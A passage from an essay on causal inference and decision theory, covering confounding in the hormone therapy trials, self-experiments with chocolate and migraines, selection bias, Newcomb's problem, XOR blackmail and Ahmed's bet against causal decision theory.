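The women's ages also mattered. Rossouw and colleagues (2007) combined the Women's Health Initiative trials and grouped the participants by time since menopause. Among women within ten years of menopause, coronary disease was 24% less common in those given hormones than in those who weren't. Among women at least twenty years past it, coronary disease was 28% more common in those given hormones. The first estimate was too uncertain to establish a benefit. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why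 the nurses' data and the trial gave different results.

A plausible common cause may account for only part of a correlation, so applying the explaining-away principle requires an estimate of how much. Hormone users did have healthier habits, but someone who blamed those habits for the entire conflict would have overlooked how researchers had defined the treatment and the possibility that its effect changes with age.

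### How can an agent learn the graph?

With a randomised trial, researchers don't need to identify every common cause. Suppose they use coin tosses to assign 100 migraine-prone people to eat chocolate and 100 to abstain. If Price's story is right, about 20 people in each group will get migraines, because the coin, not M, determines who eats chocolate. If chocolate is a trigger, with the rates in the original table, about 40 of the eaters and 7 of the abstainers will get migraines. The trial can therefore distinguish between two graphs that both fit the original data.

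The difference between the groups has a simple interpretation, which Papineau proves for acts that are independent of the outcome's other causes. Let X be the circumstances in which the act would produce the outcome, and Y the circumstances in which the outcome would happen anyway. Then

P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act) = P(X) − P(X and Y)

This is the probability that the act is decisive. If X has probability 0.3, Y has probability 0.5 and both hold together with probability 0.1, the outcome follows the act 70% of the time and its absence 50% of the time. The act is decisive in the remaining 20% of cases. The agent may never learn whether hers is one of them, but she can still base her choice on that figure. (The proof assumes that the act never prevents the outcome.)

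Even in a randomised experiment, the two groups may differ by chance, especially if they are small. Papineau also warns that an experiment can disturb the mechanism it is meant to measure. For example, people assigned a drug at random may become anxious about it, and the anxiety may interfere with a process that works normally outside the trial.

The migraine sufferer could run a trial on herself by tossing a coin each afternoon to decide whether to eat chocolate. Over 60 afternoons she would eat it on about 30. If Price is right about her, she should expect about 6 migraines on those days and 6 on the others. If chocolate triggers her migraines at the rates above, she should expect about 12 and 2. Testing herself is useful because only a minority of patients are sensitive to dietary triggers, so an average over other people may be a poor guide to her own case. The trial assumes that one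 day's chocolate does not affect the next day's headache.

She also has to follow the result of the coin toss. Suppose the result is "abstain" on 100 afternoons, she is in M on 20 of them, and she gives in to the craving on 10 of those 20. All 10 afternoons on which she eats end in a migraine, compared with 10 of the other 90, so the misleading correlation returns. She can avoid it by comparing afternoons by the result of the toss rather than by what she ate. She gets migraines on 20% of the "abstain" afternoons and 20% of the "eat" afternoons.

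If she doesn't want to experiment, she can look for something that already influences whether she eats chocolate, as a coin flip would in an experiment. Suppose a friend sometimes brings her chocolate for reasons unrelated to her health, and she eats it on 90% of the days with a gift and 30% of the days without one. If chocolate is a trigger, migraines should follow on about 37% of gift days and 17% of other days. If M is a common cause and chocolate does nothing, both figures should be 20%. The test fails if her friend brings chocolate because she looks unwell.

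Suppose she finds no difference. To conclude that chocolate is harmless, she must assume *faithfulness*. Stern defines this in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* as the condition that the only independencies between variables are those the graph implies. Faithfulness requires a correlation wherever the Markov condition doesn't rule one out, so we can infer a missing arrow from a missing correlation.

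Faithfulness can fail when two influences cancel out. Papineau uses an example from Germund Hesslow, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pill adds 2 cases per 10,000 women and pregnancy adds 5, and that 40% of women would become pregnant without the pill and none would with it. Avoiding pregnancy then prevents 0.4 × 5 = 2 cases, which exactly cancels the direct harm, so the pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated. But a woman who wouldn't become pregnant anyway gets the extra risk and none of the protection, so she has a reason not to take the pill despite the lack of correlation.

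An exact balance would be a fluke, as Papineau says, so researchers can generally rely on faithfulness. But he thinks near-cancellation is a danger, because in a limited sample a weak correlation is hard to tell from no correlation.

Even if faithfulness holds, data without randomisation can mislead when a common cause was not recorded. Fields disagree about how serious this problem is. Papineau says that epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think a careful choice of variables can often deal with it, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials, and economists who work with statistics are somewhere in between. The hormone therapy case gives some support to both sides, because the trial exposed the mistake and a better analysis of the old data then explained much of it.

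### Do other people's correlations apply to someone who is choosing?

The *reference class* problem is how to decide which group's statistics to use for a particular person. Price relied on it in his defence of eating the chocolate. He denied that the table's figure for abstainers applies to someone who abstains because of the table.

Eagle gives an example from Melanesia in the Second World War, where airstrips were correlated with deliveries of clothing, medicine and other goods. In the familiar story of the cargo cults, which Eagle notes is simpler than the real history, islanders later built imitation airstrips to bring the goods back. But the real airstrips and the deliveries had a common cause, which the imitations lacked. The old statistics therefore didn't apply to the imitations, just as the statistics about academics didn't apply to Knab's Volvo buyer.

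A similar argument applies to chocolate. Imagine 100 sufferers who have read the table and apply the evidential rule to its raw figures. They all abstain, and 20 of them get migraines. If a few eat chocolate by accident, and the accidents have nothing to do with M, about 20% of those few get migraines too. Eating chocolate and getting migraines are therefore uncorrelated in this group, so the table's raw figures don't describe it. If all 100 follow the causal rule instead, they all eat chocolate, and again 20 get migraines. The correlation in the table must have come from people who chose in some other way.

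This argument assumes that M has no influence on how people respond to the table. Suppose that, after reading it, half of the people in M still eat, but only a quarter of the others do. Then 10 of the 30 eaters (0.33) are in M, compared with 10 of the 70 abstainers (0.14), and this gap of 0.19 is still large enough for an evidential decision theorist to abstain. Changing the reference class removes the correlation only if the common cause doesn't affect the new way of deciding. The tickle defence had to make a similar assumption about motives.

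She has to judge which of her differences from other people matter. She can't avoid this by moving to a narrower reference class, because the narrowest one contains only her, on this particular afternoon, and there are no statistics for it. A causal graph can help her work out what influences her choice and whether the same thing influences the outcome. Having read a table is relevant if it changes what influences her choice, while the color of her coat is irrelevant.

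Estimates of causal effects also depend on the reference class. In a hospital where 80% of kidney stones are large, the adjusted success rates would be about 77% for open surgery and 72% for the keyhole method, instead of 83% and 78%. This wouldn't change a patient's choice, since open surgery did better with both sizes. With hormone therapy, the choice may depend on the reference class, because the estimated effect changes direction with time since menopause. So even after a patient has discounted any correlation due to a common cause, the remaining effect may be an average over people unlike her.

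Computer programs that learn by imitation can make a similar mistake about their own actions. Suppose a program is trained on records of an expert who always knows which of two boxes holds a prize and opens that one. In the records, opening the left box is perfect evidence that the prize is on the left. The program then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. If it picks the left box at random and treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, when the probability is still 0.5. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses this mistake in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series. It shows that a program avoids the mistake by treating its own actions as interventions and learning only from what it observes afterwards.

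Later work suggested that learning by imitation may be able to overcome this problem. Vuorio and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, developed a way to train an imitator to infer the hidden information from its surroundings instead of from its own actions. Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found that programs trained only on records of experts could learn to experiment first and then use what they discovered, even when the causal links were new to them. The records showed experts experimenting, so the programs could learn how to find causes as well as how to act.

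### Is a choice an intervention?

The program is clearly right to treat its own choice as an intervention, because it picked the box at random. Philosophers disagree about whether a person should think of her choices this way. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Glymour and Meek, 1994) argues that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists is about this question. On their account, both sides can use the evidential formula, but they disagree about whether to condition on an event, such as eating chocolate, or on an action that brings the event about.

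To see how this works, let I be a decision that makes the sufferer eat and that has nothing to do with M. The graph is

I → eating ← M → migraine

Eating is a common effect of I and M, so I and M are independent until someone learns whether she eats. P(M | I) is therefore 0.2, and the evidential value is −1 for deciding to eat and −2 for deciding to abstain. She therefore eats the chocolate even though she chooses whichever option would be better news. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber supports the mathematical side of this proposal by arguing that probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

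*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2016) revisits the proposal and extends it to further decision problems. Stern calls Hitchcock's position a "causal decision metatheory", which recommends using causal models to make explicit what we assume about a problem's causal structure and what question we are asking about it. This is good advice for either side, because two people who disagree about chocolate may simply be assuming different causal graphs.

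But it leaves open whether her decision is independent of M. Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether agents should see themselves as intervening, as Stern (2019) points out in the dissertation *Decision and Intervention*. Pearl thinks they always should. Stern argues against Pearl using a perfect predictor, whose predictions would match people's choices in every possible case. If anything independent of the predictor's evidence could make someone take one box or both, the prediction and the choice would sometimes differ. So nothing independent of that evidence can affect the choice, and the agent can't be intervening. Stern thinks she still has a decision to make, because she doesn't know what she will do, and that she should take one box.

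An imperfect predictor doesn't guarantee that the agent can intervene, either. In another of Stern's examples, the predictor is right 95% of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent doesn't control the air pressure, so the errors don't give her any independence from the predictor.

An agent may also be unsure whether she is intervening. She could average the two kinds of expected value, weighting them by her confidence that she is intervening. Stern calculates that with a 95% accurate predictor, she takes both boxes under this rule only if she is about 99.9% sure that she is intervening. But he rejects the rule because a choice can be independent of one common cause and not of another. He imagines Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, so the two are correlated. An obsession with Halloween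 leads children to color their skin and gets them ostracized at school. Moriah knows that iron deficiency has no effect on her intentions, but she suspects that an obsession might. If she is half sure that she is intervening, the averaging rule gives half weight to the correlation with fatigue, although she knows that this correlation is irrelevant to her choice.

Under Stern's own rule, Moriah considers what her *intention* to color her skin is evidence for, given each causal hypothesis she takes seriously. The correlation with fatigue disappears, and the correlation with being ostracized keeps some weight. This is an improvement because it discounts each correlation separately. But Moriah may then leave her skin alone to avoid evidence that she is obsessed, even though coloring it wouldn't cause her to be ostracized. Similarly, if M influences the migraine sufferer's intention to eat and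 she can't observe her craving, her intention counts as evidence of M under Stern's rule, and the rule may recommend that she abstain. A causal decision theorist would say that this repeats the original mistake.

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for the idea that choices are interventions. One is that a robot, like Drescher's choice machines, has to decide even if earlier causes fully determine what it does, so a decision theory shouldn't require its choices to be independent of those causes. Another is that some interventions, in the technical sense, are not choices. If random electrical fluctuations sometimes make an agent's arm reach for one box in Newcomb's problem, the fluctuations are independent of the predictor's evidence, but the agent has no control over them.

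The third problem arises even if she really is intervening. Suppose she is certain that an act has no effect on an outcome but is unsure how common each of them is. On one hypothesis, the intervention and the outcome each have probability 0.9. On the other, each has probability 0.1. They are independent on both hypotheses, and she considers the hypotheses equally likely, so her probability for the outcome is 0.5. If she learns that the intervention has occurred, the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the probability of the outcome becomes

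0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Smoking and cancer might both be common in one town and both rare in another, yet be unrelated within each town. A visitor who doesn't know which town she is in may treat her own smoking as evidence about the cancer rate. Conditioning on an intervention doesn't remove this correlation.

Stern's earlier decision theory deals with the third problem by giving each causal hypothesis K its plain probability, whatever she does:

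U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × sum over outcomes O of P(O | do(A) and K) × u(O)

The probability of the outcome is then 0.5 for either act. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* argues that, once we do this, we no longer need the do-operator. In Newcomb's problem, we can use one hypothesis on which the money is in the opaque box and another on which it isn't. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under each hypothesis, even if we use ordinary conditional probabilities within it. The resulting theory is essentially the causal decision theory of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, with causal models as its hypotheses.

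Papineau also denies that choices are generally interventions. Parents' wealth affects which schools they choose and, separately, how well their children do in exams. A parent's choice of an expensive school therefore isn't independent of her wealth. She should still compare schools among families as wealthy as hers, because this comparison shows what the school itself adds. Deleting an arrow is a way to calculate an act's effect, and the calculation can be right even if the act had all its usual causes.

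I find this the most convincing account of what the do-operator contributes, because it doesn't depend on any claim about free will. But it assumes that an act should be judged by what it causes, which an evidential decision theorist disputes. Cutting the arrows removes the reason to give up the chocolate, and it also supports taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. Conditioning on an intention that the common cause influences supports taking one box, but it also supports giving up the chocolate.

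## When does discounting leave a misleading correlation in place?

Cutting the arrows into an act requires a causal graph, and people rarely have a complete one. A simpler rule is to look for a common cause and discount only as much of the correlation as that cause accounts for. This works in the chocolate example, but it doesn't discount misleading correlations that come from something other than a common cause.

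### Sea levels and bread prices

The correlation between the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain, mentioned earlier, comes from an example that the philosopher Elliott Sober published in 1987. Both have risen over time, each for its own local reasons. San Pedro (2010), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces the figures that Sober used in a later version:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
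|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The average sea level is 26.5 and the average price is about 11.6. Both are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. Each is above average half the time, so if they were independent, both would be above average together a quarter of the time. Instead, this happens half the time. By Reichenbach's principle, if neither causes the other, they must have a common cause.

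Sober considers three explanations. The first is a hidden common cause, but the example excludes one by stipulation, and nothing we know about tides and bakeries suggests one. The second is that the eight years are unrepresentative, but more years of the same trends would give the same result. The third, which Sober accepts, is that the data mix populations with different causal structures. He concludes that Reichenbach's principle is false.

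Suppose a British minister can set the price of bread and owns a house on the Grand Canal. In the table, the sea is above average in every year of expensive bread and in no year of cheap bread. If he judges his options by these frequencies, he should keep bread cheap to keep his cellar dry. Bread prices and sea level have no common cause, so looking for one won't help him.

Kevin Hoover and Daniel Steel replied to Sober in 2003. As San Pedro explains, Hoover distinguishes an association, which is a property of a sample, from a correlation, which is a property of the probability model that describes the sample. He thinks Sober has shown only an association. Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine and explains it with a theorem about mixtures. If we pool an early period in which high water and expensive bread are both rare with a later one in which both are common, the two are correlated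 overall even if they are independent within each period. The same was true of smoking and cancer in the two towns in the last section. Steel concludes that Reichenbach's principle can't be applied to *non-stationary* data, whose probabilities change over time, and that Sober's example is therefore a real exception to it.

On either view, the minister should remove the trends before he looks for a common cause, for example by comparing changes from year to year instead of levels. For Sober's figures, the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.99 for the levels and 0.47 for the changes. Even the 0.47 is no basis for setting bread prices, because it depends on a single interval. The sea rises by 1 every year except between years 4 and 5, when it rises by 3 and bread happens to rise by 4.

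Removing trends can also remove a real effect if the effect is slow. Lung cancer rose decades after smoking did, so a comparison of changes within the same year could easily miss the connection.

San Pedro proposes that the date screens off the correlation. Once we know that a year is in the second half of the table, high water and expensive bread are both certain, so neither is evidence about the other. He admits that he can't make sense of the date as a cause. He suggests that the correlation is "purely formal", a product of how we model the data, and so doesn't need a causal explanation.

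Knowing the date is not enough for the minister, because no year in the second half had cheap bread. The table therefore contains no evidence about how high the sea would be if bread were cheap in one of those years, and he has to rely on what he knows about tides.

Events that screen off a correlation are also too easy to find. San Pedro draws on a theorem by Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó, which shows that any probability model can be extended to include, for each of a finite set of correlations, an event that meets Reichenbach's four conditions. The theorem applies even to the correlation between a light switch and a light. So the minister discounts too little if he discounts only correlations with a known common cause, but he could end up discounting them all if he discounts every correlation that an event in some extended model screens off. He needs to know that the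 price of bread doesn't affect the sea level.

### Patients in a hospital

Selection can create a correlation between two things that are unrelated in the population. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described the best-known example in 1946. Some doctors thought that gallbladder disease caused or aggravated diabetes, and some surgeons removed gallbladders to treat diabetes. Berkson showed that comparing a hospital's diabetic patients with patients who had an unrelated problem, such as poor eyesight, could support this treatment even if the two diseases had nothing to do with each other.

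In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people have diabetes, 10,000 have an eye problem and 10,000 have neither. In each group, 1,000 people have gallbladder disease. Gallbladder disease puts a person in the hospital with probability 0.2, an eye problem with probability 0.2 and diabetes with probability 0.05. Other illnesses put people in the third group in the hospital with probability 0.01. These causes act independently.

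| | Admitted with gallbladder disease | Admitted without it | Share of patients with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 240 | 450 | 35% |
| Eye problem | 360 | 1,800 | 17% |
| Neither | 208 | 90 | 70% |

In the hospital, gallbladder disease is twice as common among diabetics as among eye patients, although it affects 10% of both groups in the population. A surgeon who relies on this comparison needlessly removes healthy people's gallbladders. If he compares the diabetics with the third group instead, diabetes seems to protect against gallbladder disease.

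Admission to the hospital is a common effect of these conditions. Diabetes by itself rarely puts anyone in the hospital, so a diabetic patient is quite likely to have something else wrong. An eye problem better explains an admission, so it makes gallbladder disease less likely, just as the earthquake made a burglar less likely. The correlation comes from how people got into the records. The conditions have no common cause in this example, so the simpler rule gives the surgeon no reason to discount the correlation.

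A researcher can make the same mistake with good data by adjusting for a common effect. Suppose the migraine sufferer tosses a coin on 200 afternoons, eats chocolate on 100 of them and abstains on the other 100. She gets 20 migraines in each group, so chocolate seems to make no difference. But she has also recorded whether she skipped dinner, and she decides to adjust for that. Chocolate spoils her dinner half the time and a migraine spoils it 80% of the time, independently:

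| | Skipped dinner | Ate dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 18 migraines in 58 days (31%) | 2 in 42 (4.8%) |
| No chocolate | 16 in 16 (100%) | 4 in 84 (4.8%) |

She skipped dinner on 74 days, or 37% of the total. If she puts these figures into the back-door formula, she gets:

- Chocolate: 0.37 × 0.31 + 0.63 × 0.048 = about 14%
- No chocolate: 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.048 = about 40%

With adjustment for skipped dinners, chocolate seems to prevent most of her migraines. If she skipped dinner without having eaten chocolate, a migraine must have been the reason, so abstaining looks dangerous. The unadjusted migraine rates, 20% with chocolate and 20% without, were right. The back-door formula doesn't allow adjustment for an effect of the act, and skipping dinner is an effect of eating chocolate. Someone who adjusts for every measured variable to be safe can therefore bias the result of even a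 randomised trial.

When the migraine sufferer decides whether to eat the chocolate, she doesn't yet know whether she will skip dinner. People usually choose before they see what follows from their choice. But if someone can predict what an agent will do, the agent may see something that depends on her choice before she makes it.

### The termite letter

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a case called XOR blackmail, named after the "exclusive or" of logic. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if a letter asked her to. It sends her the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. The letter explains this arrangement. We assume for now that the predictor never makes a mistake.

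| | She will pay | She will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | no letter | letter |
| No termites | letter | no letter |

Given that the letter has arrived, she doesn't have termites if she pays, and she does if she refuses. The evidential values are therefore −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, because that was settled before she decided.

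The termites and the payment have no common cause. People who would pay have termites in their houses as often as people who would refuse. But the letter is a common effect of the termites and her disposition to pay, and she has received it. Her payment shows that she had the disposition, which accounts for the letter without any termites.

This is explaining away in the strict sense. Wellman and Henrion's condition holds in its most extreme form, because the letter always comes if one of the two causes is present and never comes if both or neither are:

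0 × 0 < 1 × 1

Learning of the earthquake only returned the probability of a burglary to its starting value, but learning of her payment lowers the probability of termites to zero. The predictor wouldn't have written to someone who had termites and was going to pay.

A causal decision theorist gives termites the same probability, x, whichever option she is considering:

- U(pay) = −$1,000,000x − $1,000
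- U(refuse) = −$1,000,000x

She refuses to pay. If she knows that she is someone who refuses, she also knows that the letter means there are termites and that x is 1, but paying still wouldn't help. An agent using functional decision theory considers what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different answer, and she also refuses. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a different answer would change in which cases the letter comes, but not whether there are termites.

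The tickle defence doesn't stop an evidential decision theorist from paying. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) claims that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if she already knows she is going to pay. The claim is right because the letter concerns what she will actually do. If she decides to pay and then changes her mind at the last second, the predictor foresaw that too, and the letter means that she has termites.

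If the predictor instead looked only at her decision and ignored any later change of mind, paying would fail Jeffrey's test of ratifiability and refusing would pass it. Once she had decided to pay, she could be sure that the house was free of termites, so she could then keep her $1,000 without getting any bad news.

*Functional Decision Theory* allows one exception. If she is certain from the start that she will refuse, the evidential value of paying is undefined, as the value of crossing was for the walker who never steps in front of a car, and she doesn't consider paying. But then the theory hasn't helped her find the right option, because she has to be convinced that she will take it before she applies the theory.

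### Do payers or refusers lose more?

Suppose that 1% of the houses have termites. For 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Houses with termites | Letters received | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 10 | 990 | $10,990 |
| Refusers | 10 | 10 | $10,000 |

Both groups lose the same amount to termites. The payers also send the predictor $1,000 from each of their 990 sound houses. (The equivalent sum in *Cheating Death in Damascus* would give the payers an average loss of $11,000, because it charges them even when they have termites and so don't get a letter.)

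The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it predicts payment correctly 99% of the time and bases the letter on its prediction. Among people who get the letter, those who refuse to pay have termites with probability 0.5, and those who pay have them with probability 0.0001. The expected value of refusing is therefore −$500,000, compared with about −$1,100 for paying. With this termite rate, an evidential decision theorist pays as long as the predictor is more than about 51.3% accurate.

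*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version of this case, in which an artificial agent trades on the stock market. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code sends it a message on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, since it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Across many such cases, it would lose an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses.

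An evidentialist can reply that these averages include people who never got a letter, and she has one. Among people with letters, the payers lose $1,000 each and the refusers lose $1,000,000 each. Before the letter came, she would have preferred to be a refuser and would have signed a contract to refuse, because refusers lose $990 less on average. But she now has new information. She can add that causal decision theorists reason the same way about the transparent boxes when they compare only people who see the million.

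The two comparisons are different, however. Everyone who sees the million has the same amount of money in front of her, and the groups differ only in what they take. Among people who get the letter, the payers all have sound houses and the refusers all have termites, and the houses were already that way before anyone paid. The evidentialist's comparison has the same fault as the surgeon's, because the predictor selected the people in it.

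An evidential decision theorist may not accept that it is a fault to compare people whose circumstances already differed when they chose, since those who take one box in Newcomb's problem make the same kind of comparison. But one-boxers as a whole end up richer, while payers as a whole end up poorer. If she cites the wealth of one-boxers in support of her theory, she should count the payers' losses against it.

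### Paying for weaker evidence

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge of managing the news, but they prefer an example that doesn't need a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a red or green light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. After each round, they erase his memory of it. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

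Paying can't change how the coin landed. But if John is someone who pays, this light may be red only because he paid in the previous round, so it is weaker evidence that the coin landed tails. Suppose there are 1,000 prisoners in his position, 500 of whom will be tortured whether or not they pay. If none of them pays, they see a red light 1,000 times, and in 900 of those cases the coin has landed tails. If they all pay, they see one 1,090 times, and in 945 of those cases it has landed tails. The probability of torture given a red light therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.867 if they pay, so an evidential decision theorist who cares much more about torture than about a dollar pays.

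This is another case of explaining away. The coin and an earlier payment are two possible causes of the red light, and John's payment now is evidence that he paid earlier. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone who subscribes to a service that predicts migraines and pays extra for false alarms, so that each alarm is less worrying. Philosophers disagree about how someone who may have lost his memory should reason, so Isaacs and Levinstein designed a variant with bright and dim lights to avoid that disagreement, and they get the same 0.867.

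Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory against the charge that it is ostrich-like by defining the term more narrowly. As Isaacs and Levinstein report, he would call a theory ostrich-like if it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the pill. John's behavior may not be ostrich-like by this definition, but he has still spent a dollar without making himself any safer.

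### What should an agent check?

An agent who looks only for a common cause will miss these cases. If her figures cover a period of time, she should check whether the correlation remains after she removes the trends. If they come from records, she should check whether the act and the outcome, or their causes, affected who was included. She should ask the same question about her own observations, because getting a letter can select people as effectively as being admitted to a hospital.

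For the homeowner, this means comparing payers with refusers before the predictor sends any letters. Termites affect 1% of both groups, so the correlation comes entirely from the letter. She should still take the letter into account, just as the walker should still take into account the car she saw. If she knows that she refuses, she should call an exterminator. But when she decides whether to pay, she should use the letter to settle on one probability of termites and apply it to both paying and refusing.

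This check can't replace the search for a common cause, because nobody selected the people in the original chocolate table by a common effect. It also leaves the correlation in Newcomb's problem in place, because that correlation doesn't depend on selection either.

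## When does discounting throw out a link worth acting on?

An agent who checks for trends, selection and common causes will ignore many correlations that would mislead her. But the screening-off test that explains away the correlation between chocolate and migraines also explains away correlations that she should obviously act on. So the explaining-away principle needs a limit on which facts may count against a correlation.

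### The current in the wire

Suppose current flows 95% of the time when a lamp's switch is on and, because of faulty wiring, 1% of the time when it is off. The bulb lights 98% of the time that current reaches it. The chance that the lamp is lit is 93% if the switch is on and 1% if it is off. But once we know that current is flowing, the chance is 98% whether the switch is on or off.

The current screens off the switch from the lamp as completely as the pre-migraine state M screens off chocolate from migraines. But flipping the switch still turns on the lamp, so screening off alone is no reason to discount the switch.

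Researchers make the same mistake when they adjust for an intermediate step. Suppose chocolate triggers migraines by bringing on M, at the rates in the original table. A statistician who puts M into the back-door formula gets a migraine probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for both eating and abstaining. That answer would be right under Price's story, but here the true probabilities are 0.40 for eating and 0.067 for abstaining. A sufferer who trusts the statistician's answer eats the chocolate for an expected value of −3, when she could have had −0.67 by abstaining.

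An agent should leave out an intermediate step only if it doesn't apply to her, as pregnancy doesn't apply to some of the women in Hesslow's birth control pill example.

An easy remedy is to admit only facts from before the act. This excludes the current but still lets the agent take account of a power cut she already knows about. But the remedy has a problem if determinism is true.

### If the past settles everything

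Let T be the complete state of the world a thousand years ago. In a deterministic world, T fixes whether the agent flicks the switch tonight and whether the lamp lights. If both happen, each has probability 1 given T, and Reichenbach's equation holds because 1 = 1 × 1. T is earlier than the act and influences both the act and the lamp's lighting. If we may use any earlier fact to discount a correlation, we can use T to discount this one and every other, and the agent has no reason to do anything.

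A causal decision theorist can answer that T affects the lamp through the switch, so T and the switch aren't rival explanations. If we cut the arrow from T to the switch and leave T alone, the lamp still depends on the switch. To give this answer, she has to imagine the switch moving differently after the same past. The laws rule that out, but imagining it seems harmless in the case of a lamp.

The question also has an arithmetical answer, which doesn't rely on causation. A fact removes a reason for acting only if it makes the outcome equally likely on both options. Suppose T made it 99.9% likely, instead of certain, that the agent flicks the switch. Reichenbach's measure of the correlation, P(both) − P(flick) × P(light), would shrink to about 0.0009. But the lamp would still light with probability 0.93 if she flicked the switch and 0.01 if she didn't, so her reason to flick it would be just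 as strong. When T makes the act certain, the second probability is undefined because she never leaves the switch alone, so we can't conclude from T that the two options are equally good.

### Facts an agent can know while undecided

The natural fix is to allow only facts that the agent knows while she is still undecided. Nobody knows T, and anyone who knew it and could do the calculation would also know what she was going to do. But the careful walker knows about the car and still has to choose. The fix is also justified apart from these cases, because an agent can choose only on the basis of what she knows.

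But it makes the principle almost redundant. An evidential decision theorist already takes into account everything she knows, so if a known fact screens off a correlation, that correlation makes no difference to her calculation anyway. And the migraine sufferer who doesn't know whether she is in M goes back to using the figures 0.40 and 0.067, so she gives up chocolate.

To let her eat it, the repair must allow facts that she *could* know while undecided. M is one of these, because people in M sometimes abstain, but T is not.

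We can test this version by making M stronger. Suppose M makes 99.9% of the people in it eat chocolate, and only 0.1% of other people eat it. A sufferer could learn that she is in M and still have a choice to make, so under the rule she should ignore the correlation and eat. Now suppose everyone in M eats chocolate and nobody else does. If she learned that she was in M, she would know that she was going to eat, so M no longer counts. Under the rule she should now abstain, even though the evidence has hardly changed and chocolate is as harmless as before.

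A defender could accept the jump on the grounds that abstaining now guarantees that she isn't in M. That would be more convincing if the rule had given this guarantee's near equivalent any weight at 99.9%. As it stands, the rule looks made to fit the ordinary chocolate case and the total state of the world. (Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) gives beliefs about whether unaffected facts determine the act a graded role in choosing.)

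### Reading your own brain scan

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's brain and finds one of two equally common states. 99% of people in the first state take one box, and 99% of people in the second take both. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it finds the first state and otherwise leaves it empty. If the agent doesn't know her state, the evidential expected values are the usual ones, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

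Now the predictor hands her the scan. She can tell from it what the box contains, so evidential and causal decision theorists alike take both boxes, as they do when the boxes are transparent.

This gives an evidential decision theorist a strange reason to leave the scan in its envelope. If she doesn't read it, she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she reads it, she will take both boxes whatever it shows. She then expects only $11,000, if the predictor is also 99% accurate about people who read their scans. So she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the envelope shut, though opening it can't remove any money from the box. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way and wouldn't pay anything.

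A predictor can also be 99% accurate because her brain state completely fixes her choice and only equipment faults cause errors, as with Drescher's predictor. In that case, nothing she could learn about her brain while still undecided would screen off her choice from the money. Under the repaired rule, she should therefore take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second, although both are equally accurate and offer the same payoffs.

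Leslie denies that the source of the errors makes a significant difference to his choice. He compares two computers that each mispredict him 8% of the time, one because its voltage fluctuates and the other because its model of him is crude. He takes one box with either computer. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes each time, but agrees that the source of the errors doesn't matter. Both sides therefore reject the distinction that the repaired rule makes.

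### A bet on the distant past

So far, holding the past fixed has only cost a causal decision theorist money when somebody predicted her choice. Arif Ahmed tried to show that it can cost her money without a predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), he imagines Suzie, who believes in determinism but also believes that she is free to raise her hand or lower it. Proposition P says that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. By raising her hand she bets $1 on P at 10 to 1, and by lowering it she bets $10 on P at 1 to 10:

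| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing she does now affects the state of the world in 10 million BC. If x is her probability for P, the causal values in dollars are:

- U(raise) = 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1
- U(lower) = x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10

Raising her hand is better by $9 whatever x is, so she raises it. But then the past didn't determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she had lowered it, P would have been true and she would have won $1. Only two of the four results in the table can happen, and an evidential decision theorist compares just those two.

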